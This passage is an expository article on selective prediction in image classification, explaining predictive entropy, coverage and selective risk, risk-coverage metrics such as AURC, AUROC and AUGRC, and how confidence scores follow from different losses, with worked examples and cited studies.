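# Predictive Entropy for Selective Prediction in Image Classification

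## Abstaining on uncertain images: the basic idea

In selective prediction, also called selective classification, a classifier answers on some inputs and abstains on the others. Images it abstains on usually go to a person with the relevant training, such as a radiologist or a taxonomist. Separating trustworthy answers from doubtful ones requires a score, and predictive entropy is a common choice. It measures how widely a network spreads its probability over the possible classes, so it is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it.

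*On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification* (2026) gives a current example from routine biological monitoring. The system classifies a specimen automatically when the model is confident and passes it to a taxonomist otherwise. Full automation would be unreliable because some species look very similar and others are so rare that the model has very few training images of them. Sending every specimen to a taxonomist would save no work. This approach saves experts time without having to change the model, whereas active learning has a person label the most informative images to improve the model.

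### From an image to probabilities

A network that sorts images into K classes ends in K raw scores, one per class, known as logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax outputs are all positive and sum to one. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is a popular measure of confidence.

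Suppose a network classifies images as cat, dog, fox or rabbit, and a photograph produces the logits 5, 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives probabilities of about 0.930, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006, so the network predicts cat. If the first logit were 3 instead of 5, the network would still predict cat, but the probability would fall to 0.644. Softmax uses the exponential function, which grows so fast that modest differences between logits become large differences between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, trace the high confidence of many wrong predictions to this rapid growth.

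### Predictive entropy

Predictive entropy condenses the whole probability vector into one number:

H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

The logarithm is natural throughout, and a class with probability zero contributes nothing. Three vectors over four classes show the range.

| Prediction | Probabilities | Sum of the terms | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-certain | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.030 + 3 × 0.046 | 0.168 |
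| Split between two classes | 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 2 × 0.350 + 2 × 0.046 | 0.791 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 4 × 0.347 | 1.386 |

Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes have equal shares: 1.386 for four classes, 2.303 for ten and 6.908 for a thousand. An entropy of 1.2 is therefore close to the maximum in a four-class problem but fairly low in a thousand-class one, so a cut-off from one task does not carry over to another. In the near-certain row, most of the entropy comes from the three classes with probability 0.01, because each contributes more than the class with probability 0.97.

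Real classifiers produce values across much of this range. *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) reports a top probability of 0.988 and an entropy of 0.081 for a common benign lesion, and 0.941 and 0.254 for a melanoma. A third image had a top probability of only 0.553 and an entropy of 1.039. If the remaining 0.447 had all gone to one other class, the entropy would have been about 0.69, so the model must have spread it over several. The model still classified this image correctly, so abstaining on it would have taken a specialist's time without preventing an error. Any selective system will abstain on some images that it would have classified correctly.

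*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) points out that entropy rises both when an image is inherently ambiguous and when the model lacks knowledge, so a high value alone does not show which is the cause. This often does not matter when deciding whether to withhold an answer, because both conditions make an error more likely.

### The selective classifier

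A selective classifier has two parts: an ordinary classifier f, which always names a class, and a confidence score κ, which ranks predictions from most to least trusted. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) combine the two with a threshold τ, so that the system returns f(x) if κ(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. Entropy is high when trust should be low, so the confidence score is the negative entropy, κ(x) = −H(p(x)). The system therefore answers when the entropy is at or below −τ.

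Two quantities describe the result. Write g(x) = 1 if the system answers on image x and g(x) = 0 if it abstains. Over N labelled images,

coverage = (number of images with g = 1) / N

selective risk = (number of wrong answers among images with g = 1) / (number of images with g = 1)

Coverage is the share of images on which the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Over a whole population, coverage is E[g(x)], where g(x) is 1 if the classifier answers and 0 if it abstains, and selective risk is the expected value of the loss times g(x), divided by coverage. Because selective risk excludes the withheld images, a system can reach a very low risk by answering on almost none of them, so a risk figure is almost meaningless without its coverage.

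To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a classifier labels ten images with predictive entropies of 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.17, 0.30, 0.41, 0.62, 0.79, 1.05 and 1.24, and gets the fifth, eighth and tenth wrong.

| Highest entropy answered | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.79 | 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 0.62 | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 0.17 | 40% | 0 of 4 | 0% |

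At 70% coverage, a person reviews three images, two of which the classifier got wrong. The classifier got the third right, so reviewing it is wasted effort. No one reviews the misclassified image at entropy 0.30. To catch that error, the operator would have to lower the limit below 0.30, which would also withhold two more correct answers.

The whole procedure, then, runs as follows:

1. Run each image through the network and keep both the predicted class and the full probability vector.
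2. Compute the entropy of each vector.
3. Sort the images from lowest entropy to highest.
4. Cut the list where coverage or selective risk reaches the desired level.
5. Accept the predictions above the cut and hand the images below it to a person.

Setting the cutoff by risk requires labels, because errors can't be counted without them, but setting it by coverage does not. *AURA* (2026), a system that infers from microscope images of *E. coli* which antibiotics acted on the bacteria, sets its cutoff by coverage. It uses negative entropy as its main confidence score and abstains on the images with the lowest confidence until it meets a target coverage. When images arrive one at a time, there is no list to sort, so the operator sorts an earlier set once, notes the entropy at the cutoff and compares each new image's entropy with that value.

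### Why the order matters and the values do not

The five steps use entropy values only to rank images. Doubling every entropy, or dividing each by log K to scale it from 0 to 1, does not change the ranking, so at any given coverage the system answers the same images and makes the same mistakes. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) require only that a confidence score give a coherent ranking, and they leave aside the dispute over whether softmax outputs should be treated as probabilities. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) states more generally that, with a threshold rule, performance depends only on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness.

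Calibration is a different property, the agreement between a classifier's stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the predictions a well-calibrated classifier makes with 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins of predictions grouped by confidence, weighted by bin size.

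A classifier can be well calibrated without ranking its predictions usefully, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. If a classifier assigns 80% confidence to every image and is right on 80% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't help decide which images to reject because they are all the same. Another classifier might assign 99% to every image it gets right and 97% to every image it gets wrong. The 97% is badly miscalibrated, since none of those predictions are correct, but abstaining whenever confidence is below 98% would remove every error.

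Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiments come close to that second case. They fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%, although the images contained no digit. Still, in a random pair of one digit and one noise image, the digit had the higher top probability about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for an uninformative score. Top probability also helped separate correct answers from ordinary mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the network's wrong answers had an average top probability of 80%, yet a random correct answer outscored a random wrong one 93% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the error rate was 20.7% and the correct answer scored higher 87% of the time. The 80% average is weaker evidence of bad calibration than it looks, because even a perfectly calibrated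 classifier makes some errors at high confidence, but this doesn't explain the 91% average on noise, where no answer could be correct.

Rabanser and Papernot tested whether better calibration also improves the ordering of images. They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100 and applied temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number before softmax. Calibration error fell for every network, but the gap between each network's selective accuracy and the accuracy that a perfect ordering would allow barely changed. Unlike doubling every score, temperature scaling can change the order of some images, but the effect in these experiments was small.

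Poor calibration still matters when someone takes the scores at face value. An operator who answers whenever the network is 95% sure, expecting one error in twenty, will get a different error rate if predictions scored at 95% are not correct 95% of the time. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, warns that poorly calibrated scores can undermine even a carefully chosen threshold, which seems to conflict with the claim that only the order of the scores matters. The conflict mostly disappears if the operator sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled images, because the count shows how reliable a given score is, whatever its nominal value.

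### Origins

The idea predates the networks that now use it. C. K. Chow studied the option to reject in a 1957 paper on character recognition, where a machine could leave symbols it could not read to a human. Chow assumed that the true class probabilities were available and derived the best rule for a fixed penalty per rejection. Chow's 1970 paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate of such an optimal system. Entropy entered this literature the same year, when Hellman and Raviv's *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* related the probability of a wrong decision to equivocation, the average entropy that remains about the class after seeing the observation, and showed how rejections change the bounds on that probability.

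Forty years later, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term "selective classification" and focused on the trade-off between risk and coverage. They studied an idealised setting in which some available classifier makes no errors. The best strategy for guaranteeing zero risk in this setting is to abstain wherever the classifiers that fit the training data disagree. They distinguished this strategy from thresholding a soft score, which they described as the commonly used heuristic.

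Deep learning researchers adopted the heuristic. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline for detecting errors. In a footnote, they also tried the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the softmax output from the uniform distribution, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence equals log K − H(p), so it ranks images exactly as negative entropy does. Its detection results correlated highly with those of the maximum softmax probability.

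Geifman and El-Yaniv then applied selective classification to deep image networks, again using the top softmax value as the score. Their CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered on every image. On held-out images, 4.9% of its answers were wrong at 96% coverage, 2.6% at 90% and 0.9% at 79%. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they could guarantee with 99.9% probability that, at almost 60% coverage, the true class would be missing from the network's five best guesses at most 2% of the time. They offered some intuition based on the activity of individual neurons, but knew of no rigorous explanation for why such a simple score works.

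## Measuring whether the ranking separates right from wrong

A selective risk describes one coverage, so it doesn't show whether a confidence score is good in general. Researchers therefore look at the risk over all coverages and often reduce the result to one number. They use several such numbers, which sometimes rank two classifiers differently.

A small example makes the disagreements easier to follow. In this example, a classifier labels ten new images and gets three wrong. When the images are sorted from lowest to highest entropy, the errors fall at ranks 6, 9 and 10. A perfect order would put them at ranks 8, 9 and 10.

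| Images answered | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Selective risk in a perfect order | Wrong answers as a share of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

### The risk-coverage curve and its area

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. In the example, the risk stays at 0 up to half coverage, then jumps to 0.167 when the classifier gets the sixth image wrong. It falls to 0.125 at 80% coverage, because the classifier gets images 7 and 8 right, and rises to 0.3, the ordinary error rate, at full coverage. Withholding more images therefore doesn't always lower the risk.

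The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, is the average height of the curve. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a comparison of confidence scores for image classification, computes it from the selective risk Rₖ among the first k images:

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ Rₖ

The ten risks add up to 0.957, so the AURC is 0.096. This is the average error rate an operator would get from picking one of the ten coverages at random. Lower is better, but a classifier that makes mistakes can't reach zero. Even the perfect order has an AURC of 0.065, because the three errors still count at full coverage. In a random order, the expected risk is 0.3 at every coverage, so the expected AURC is also 0.3. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses this constant risk as its baseline.

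Papers compute AURC differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points of the curve with straight lines, starts at a coverage of 1/n instead of 0, and divides the area by the width of the coverage range. On the ten images, this gives 0.090 instead of 0.096. This gap shrinks as the test set grows, but small differences between papers may come only from how AURC was computed. For tied scores, *ShiftGuard* averages over random orders within each tied group, so the result doesn't depend on the order in which the images were stored.

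Cross-validation trains a separate network on each of several splits of the data. The Pap smear study fits a different temperature in each of its five splits, so the same confidence value can mean different things in different splits. The study warns that the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five splits' AURCs. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) avoids this problem by ranking images only within each split.

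### Comparing classifiers of different accuracy

AURC depends on how many errors a classifier makes as well as where they fall in the ranking, so a more accurate classifier can have the better AURC even if its ranking is useless. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate this with two imaginary stock-market models. Model A is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but it gives 0.6 to every correct prediction and 0.4 to every wrong one. An investor can avoid all of model B's errors by ignoring predictions at 0.4, while model A's scores don't help find its errors. Yet model A has the better AURC, at 0.05 compared with 0.12 for model B by their calculation. The exact area for a perfect ranking at 40% accuracy is closer to 0.23, which makes the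 gap even wider.

Excess AURC (E-AURC) is a model's AURC minus the AURC that a perfect ordering of the same predictions would have. It is 0.096 − 0.065 = 0.031 in the ten-image example and 0 for model B. It measures how much a perfect ordering would reduce the average risk.

E-AURC also depends on accuracy. Galil and colleagues compare a classifier that is right 20% of the time with one that is right 80% of the time, each giving the same confidence to every image. Neither ranks its predictions, so a pure measure of ranking should give them the same score. Their AURCs are 0.8 and 0.2, and perfect ordering would lower these to about 0.48 and 0.02. E-AURC is therefore about 0.32 at 20% accuracy and 0.18 at 80%.

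The normalised version, NAURC, comes from Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*. It divides the excess by the distance between a random and a perfect order:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (R − AURC*)

Here AURC* is the value for the perfect order and R is the error rate at full coverage. Both constant-score classifiers now get a 1. The ten-image example gets 0.031 / 0.235, or about 0.13, so its entropy ranking covers 87% of the distance from a random order to a perfect one. Rescaling helps when accuracies differ, but it doesn't change the weight AURC gives each error.

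### How much each misplaced error counts

For error detection, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a random wrong one. It gives every pair of a correct and a wrong prediction equal weight. Hendrycks and Gimpel's percentages are AUROC values. The ten images contain 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Two are in the wrong order, because the error at rank 6 comes ahead of the correct predictions at ranks 7 and 8, so the AUROC is 19/21, or 0.905. Galil and colleagues measured values from 0.77 to 0.88 across 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers, with top probability as the score.

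AUROC measures only ranking, so it can improve while the classifier becomes less accurate. Suppose the classifier also misclassifies image 8, with the entropy unchanged. Accuracy drops from 70% to 60%, but only one of the 24 pairs is now out of order, and the AUROC rises to 0.958. Galil and colleagues answer an objection of this kind from Ding and colleagues by saying that extra errors don't raise AUROC by themselves, since a classifier whose order was already perfect would gain nothing. This reply is reasonable for comparing scores on one fixed classifier, but someone choosing between classifiers also needs to look at accuracy.

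AURC gives far more weight to errors near the top of the order. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, derive the amount that an error at rank t adds:

(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

With ten images, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the AURC, an error at rank 2 adds 0.193, and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010. The first image is the whole answered set at 10% coverage and half of it at 20%, so an error there raises the selective risk sharply.

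Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with generalized risk, which divides the number of wrong answers by all images instead of only the answered ones. The last column of the table above shows it. Generalized risk is the share of all incoming images that the system labels wrongly without passing them to a person. The area under its curve, AUGRC, averages that share over all coverages. With a for accuracy, it has a simple form:

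AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

For the ten images this is 2/21 × 0.21 + 0.045 = 0.065. Of this, 0.045 is unavoidable at 70% accuracy and 0.020 comes from the misplaced error at rank 6. (The perfect order's AURC is also 0.065, by coincidence.) Moving an error up one rank always adds 1/N².

AUGRC also depends on how the area is computed. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) joins the points with straight lines, so an error with r images ranked ahead of it adds (n − r − ½)/n². The three errors in the example add 0.045, 0.015 and 0.005, for a total of 0.065. Averaging the last column over the ten coverages would instead give 0.080. Kuboyama notes that this choice can change the outcome of a comparison.

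Three other orderings of ten images show how far the measures can diverge.

| Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AURC | NAURC | AUROC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.324 | 1.10 | 0.667 | 0.115 |
| 4, 6, 10 | 70% | 0.184 | 0.51 | 0.667 | 0.115 |
| 4, 5, 6, 10 | 60% | 0.269 | 0.54 | 0.625 | 0.170 |

The two orderings with three errors have the same accuracy and the same number of misplaced pairs, but one has a much higher AURC because of a single error at rank 1. That ordering's NAURC of 1.10 is worse than random, although two thirds of its pairs are in the right order. The classifier with four errors is less accurate and has a lower AUROC, but its AURC is better than that ordering's.

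Traub and colleagues found such a reversal on CIFAR-10. They compared predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several passes through a network with random units switched off, with a score from DeepGamblers, a training method that teaches a network when to abstain. DeepGamblers had both the higher accuracy and the better ranking, but the entropy score had the better AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors by DeepGamblers, as only four of its 446 errors fell in the most confident 27% of images. The most confidently misclassified images were highly ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so mistakes in the test labels may have influenced the comparison.

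The choice of measure also affected the results of a benchmark of 13 confidence scores, where switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of six datasets. The rankings were stable when Traub and colleagues resampled the test images, so the changes are unlikely to be due to chance.

Heavy weight on errors at the top of the list is appropriate for an operator who plans to answer only the safest tenth of images, and harder to justify for one who will answer most of them. AUGRC suits the second operator better, but it can also mislead, because high accuracy can outweigh poor ranking. A classifier with 90% accuracy and random confidence scores has an AUGRC of 0.05, better than the 0.065 in the ten-image example, even though its scores are useless for deciding which images to withhold.

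### Coverage at a required accuracy, and curves that cross

An operator who knows what accuracy the job requires can use the selective accuracy constraint (SAC) instead of the averages. The SAC is the largest coverage at which a classifier reaches a given accuracy. In the ten-image example, it is 50% for a target of 90% and 80% for a target of 85%. The size of that jump shows the SAC's main weakness, which is that a single error can change the SAC substantially on a small test set. A SAC also describes only one target, and a classifier that does well at 95% accuracy may do badly at 99%.

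SAC can reveal failures that average metrics miss. Galil and colleagues compare two ImageNet classifiers, EfficientNet-V2-XL and a vision transformer called ViT-B/32-SAM. EfficientNet has better overall accuracy and a better AURC, but its accuracy never exceeds 95% at any coverage, while the transformer's exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%. Cattelan and Silva find the same pattern with a stricter target, a 2% error rate. The transformer reaches it at 36.2% coverage, but EfficientNet never does. At low coverage, EfficientNet's error rate rises as it withholds more images.

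When two risk-coverage curves cross like this, the classifier with the lower average risk over the whole range can be the worse choice at the coverage an operator needs. Suppose a rival to the ten-image classifier makes only two errors, at ranks 2 and 10 of its own order. Its AURC is 0.203, about twice the original's 0.096. The original is better from 20% to 50% coverage, but at 90% the rival gets one of nine answers wrong and the original gets two. An operator with only enough staff to review a tenth of the images should choose the rival, despite its worse AURC.

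Galil and colleagues suggest averaging the risk only over the coverages that matter. Averaged over 80%, 90% and 100%, the risk is 0.216 for the original and 0.145 for the rival, which correctly favours the rival for that operator. The problem also arises outside constructed examples. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports a Monte Carlo dropout experiment in which a method had a favourable area because it did well between 50% and 70% coverage, although it did worse at 80%, where the comparison mattered.

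### Statistics computed on the retained images

Medical studies often judge a two-class system by its AUC, the probability that a random diseased image gets a higher disease score than a random healthy one. The calculation is the same as for the AUROC above, but it pairs diseased with healthy images instead of correct with wrong predictions. AUC computed on only the retained images can fall as the system withholds more predictions, even when abstention removes errors efficiently, because abstention also changes the mix of classes.

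Suppose a system assesses ten diseased and ten healthy images and calls an image diseased when the disease probability exceeds 0.5.

| | Diseased images | Healthy images |
|---|---|---|
| Low entropy, retained | one at 0.95, one at 0.01 | nine between 0.02 and 0.10 |
| High entropy, withheld | six at 0.65, two at 0.45 | one at 0.55 |

On all twenty images, accuracy is 80% and AUC is 0.88. On the eleven retained images, accuracy rises to 91%, but AUC falls to 0.50. AUC falls because of the diseased image at 0.01, which scores below every healthy image. Its score hasn't changed, but it was one of ten diseased images and is now one of two, so it accounts for half of the pairs of diseased and healthy images.

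Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, show that removing a diseased image raises AUC if its rank from the lowest disease score, divided by the number of images, is no more than the AUC times the share of healthy images. In the example, this limit is 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44. The missed image ranks 1st of 20, or 0.05, so withholding it would raise AUC. The eight uncertain diseased images all lie above the limit. Removing any one of them would lower AUC, because each outscores at least nine of the ten healthy images, while diseased images outscore 88% of them on average. Pugnana and Ruggieri therefore choose the band of withheld scores to suit AUC, whereas an entropy threshold in a two-class problem always withholds a band centred on 0.5.

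Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, has a similar problem. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Suppose a classifier labels 100 healthy and 100 diseased images and gets 90 of each right. Accuracy is 90% and kappa is 0.80. The classifier then withholds 100 images, 90 of them diseased, and correctly labels 86 of the 90 remaining healthy images and 9 of the 10 remaining diseased ones. It is now more accurate on healthy images, equally accurate on diseased ones and right 95% of the time overall. Kappa still falls to 0.75, because with so few diseased images left, the chance agreement rises from 50% to about 80%.

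A change in retained-set AUC or kappa therefore doesn't show whether the ranking is good. This matters for the falling AUC on Indian retina images, discussed in the section on images that differ from the training data. An evaluation should also report the number of retained images in each class and the errors among them. *Not Just How Much, But Where* reports something similar, the error rate among retained images from the classes where mistakes are most dangerous. But that rate can be based on very few images if the system withholds most of the images in such a class.

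### Why real classifiers fall short of the perfect order

These measures show how far a classifier's ranking is from perfect, but not why. Rabanser and Papernot break this distance down into its possible causes. They start with the best selective accuracy that a classifier with overall accuracy a could reach at coverage c. This upper limit is 1 when c ≤ a, because the classifier could answer only images it gets right, and a/c when c > a. The gap Δ(c) is the upper limit minus the accuracy the classifier achieves at that coverage.

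In the ten-image example, the gap is 0.167 at 60% coverage, 0.143 at 70% and zero everywhere else. Its average over the ten coverages is 0.031, the same as the E-AURC. Rabanser and Papernot prove, with the argument written out for two classes, that the gap is at most the sum of several terms:

- Bayes noise is uncertainty in the images themselves. If a blurred photograph could equally well show a cat or a dog, even the best possible classifier will sometimes be wrong about it.
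- Approximation error arises when the network isn't flexible enough to match the best possible classifier.
- Ranking error arises when the confidence score picks the wrong images to answer. It is the average true chance of a correct answer among the best images to accept at that coverage, minus the same average among the images the score actually accepts.
- Statistical noise comes from measuring on a limited number of test images. It shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of that number.
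- The remaining slack covers imperfect training and distribution shift, along with smaller effects such as tied scores and thresholds set on too few images.

The sum is an upper bound, so the terms don't divide the gap into exact shares. The terms also interact, since a larger network may both reduce approximation error and improve the ranking. We also can't identify the cause of a single prediction's result from the result alone. The error at rank 6 might come from a poor confidence score or from a photograph whose label no one could have predicted.

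Experiments support the role of the first two terms. Rabanser and Papernot found that the larger of their three CIFAR-100 networks came closer to their upper limits, as did the larger networks on StanfordCars, a set of car photographs in 196 classes. They also used repeated human labels to find the CIFAR images people disagreed on most, and selective accuracy was lower on the noisier groups.

Ranking error is of most interest to anyone choosing a confidence score, because a better score could remove it without changing the predictions. To look for it, Rabanser and Papernot tested whether a second network could predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence did. They compared ordinary top probability, top probability after temperature scaling, self-adaptive training (which revises uncertain labels during training and adds an option to abstain) and an ensemble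 of five networks. For each method the test ran as follows:

1. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on 80% of the training images and kept the other 20% aside.
2. After each pass through the training data, they extracted 512 numbers from the layer just before the output, which summarise what the network has detected in an image.
3. They trained a small network, the loss predictor, on the held-out 20% to predict from those numbers whether the classifier would be wrong.
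4. On the test images, they compared its squared error with that of a simple estimate, one minus the classifier's top probability. The reduction in squared error is the loss predictor's advantage.

The simple estimate that Rabanser and Papernot call "self-entropy" is not predictive entropy. If the loss predictor has a large advantage, the network's internal features contain information about its mistakes that the top probability lacks.

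| Dataset | Growth in the loss predictor's advantage during training |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Close to zero for all four methods |
| CIFAR-100 | Large for top probability, with or without temperature scaling; near zero for self-adaptive training and the ensemble |
| StanfordCars | Larger still for top probability, with or without temperature scaling; noticeable for self-adaptive training; only the ensemble consistently resisted improvement |

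Rabanser and Papernot conclude that confidence scores capture most of the available ranking information on CIFAR-10 but miss much of it on the harder datasets. They also describe a classifier as effectively optimal whenever the loss predictor can't improve on its confidence scores.

That conclusion is too strong for the experiment. The plotted values show how the advantage changed after the first pass through the training data, so a value near zero could hide an advantage that was there from the start. Squared error also depends on calibration, so a loss predictor could gain an advantage by correcting overconfident probabilities without improving the ranking of images. The advantage still grew strongly on CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars after temperature scaling, which partly answers the concern about calibration. Even if the second network fails to predict an error, more data or a stronger predictor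 might detect it.

Rabanser and Papernot state that, at any coverage, ranking error is at most the square root of twice the best possible value of this advantage. But their proof drops a division by coverage, so it supports only a weaker guarantee when a classifier answers few images. The experiment is better read as a way to detect unused information than as a measurement of ranking error. Its results on CIFAR-100 and StanfordCars give good reason to look for a score that orders the images better than top probability does.

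## Choosing a score: entropy, top probability or margin

If a network's class probabilities were exactly right, the loss the operator wants to avoid would determine the best ranking of images, and nobody would need experiments to choose a confidence score. Top probability would give the best ranking when every wrong answer counts the same, while entropy would give the best ranking for a different loss that evaluates the whole probability vector. Real probabilities are only approximately right, so theory gives a sensible default but can't guarantee which score will perform best.

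### Withholding the images with the highest expected loss

Suppose image x belongs to class y with probability p(y|x), and ℓ(y, f(x)) is the loss from answering f(x) when the true class is y. The expected loss from answering is

r(x) = Σ_y p(y|x) ℓ(y, f(x))

An operator can pose the problem in three ways: assign a penalty to each withheld image and minimise the total loss, set a maximum selective risk and answer as many images as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the risk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that all three lead to the same strategy, which is to answer when r(x) is below a threshold and abstain when it is above. Only the threshold differs. If r(x) equals the threshold for many images, the system may have to answer a random share of them to meet its target.

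At a fixed coverage, swapping an answered image for a withheld one with a lower expected loss lowers the selective risk. The risk is therefore lowest when the system answers the images with the lowest expected loss.

When the operator sets a penalty per withheld image, the threshold on r(x) equals that penalty. When the operator sets a maximum risk, the threshold can be higher than that maximum, because images with a low chance of error bring down the average. If half the images have a 1% chance of error and the other half 8%, answering all of them gives a selective risk of 4.5%. An operator with a 5% limit can therefore answer every image, including those at 8%.

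Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* that the same order minimises the expected area under the risk-coverage curve. The loss at each rank contributes to the area with the weight that Traub and colleagues derived for an error at that rank. These weights shrink down the list, so the expected area is smallest when the images with the lowest expected loss come first.

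### The loss behind each score

The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the classifier names its most probable class, its expected loss is the probability of being wrong, or 1 minus the top probability. Ranking by top probability is therefore optimal for minimizing the number of errors. Assigning a loss to abstention as well gives Chow's rule. For example, if the loss from having a person check an image is a tenth of the loss from an error, the system should answer whenever the top probability is at least 0.9.

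Log loss instead charges the classifier minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true class. The charge is 0.105 if that probability was 0.9 and 4.605 if it was 0.01. If the probabilities are right, class k turns up with probability pₖ and costs −log pₖ, so the expected charge is

Σₖ pₖ × (−log pₖ) = H(p)

This is the predictive entropy. Jaskari, Sahlsten and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for robust diabetic retinopathy classification*, use this derivation to explain that a hospital minimises the average log loss on the images it keeps when it refers the highest-entropy images to a doctor. This is not the same as minimising the number of wrong diagnoses.

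A third common loss, the Brier loss, sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Its expected value is the Gini index, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which is also the chance of being wrong when guessing a class at random in proportion to the probabilities.

| Loss | Charge when the true class is y | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
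| Zero-one | 0 if the answer is right, 1 if it is wrong | 1 − maxₖ pₖ |
| Log | −log p_y | −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ (entropy) |
| Brier | (1 − p_y)² + Σ pₖ² over the other classes | 1 − Σₖ pₖ² (Gini index) |

The margin, another popular score, is the top probability minus the second-highest, which isn't the expected value of any of these losses. It is useful because it shows how wrong the probabilities would have to be to change the predicted class. With a margin of 0.2, for example, the prediction changes if a little over 0.1 of probability moves from the first class to the second.

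Some systems instead use the margin between the two highest logits, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two highest probabilities. Cattelan and Silva trace this version to 1990 work by Le Cun and colleagues, apparently the earliest real application of a score computed directly from logits. Dividing all logits by a temperature doesn't change how this margin ranks images.

### Two classes

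With two classes, the top probability m determines the other scores, because the other class has probability 1 − m. Entropy is −m log m − (1 − m) log(1 − m), the Gini index is 2m(1 − m) and the margin is 2m − 1. As m rises from 0.5 to 1, entropy and the Gini index steadily fall and the margin steadily rises. All four scores therefore rank the images in the same order, from most to least confident, and lead the system to answer the same images at any given coverage. Someone building a benign-or-malignant classifier can use whichever score is most convenient.

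This holds only if both kinds of error have the same loss. Suppose missing a melanoma has a loss of 10 and a false alarm has a loss of 1. For an image with a 10% chance of melanoma, answering "benign" has an expected loss of 1.0 and answering "melanoma" has an expected loss of 0.9. For an image with a 40% chance, answering "melanoma" has an expected loss of 0.6. The system should therefore withhold the first image before the second. Entropy gives the opposite order, because it is 0.325 for the first image and 0.673 for the second. Top probability, margin and the Gini index also give the opposite order. With unequal losses, the operator has to compute r(x) from the losses.

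### More than two classes

With more classes, the scores can rank predictions differently even when all errors are equally serious. The first two rows below are one pair to compare, and the last two are another, taken from Kuboyama.

| Probabilities | Chance of error | Margin | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.940 |
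| 0.60, 0.39, 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.488 | 0.720 |
| 0.55, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.596 | 1.000 |

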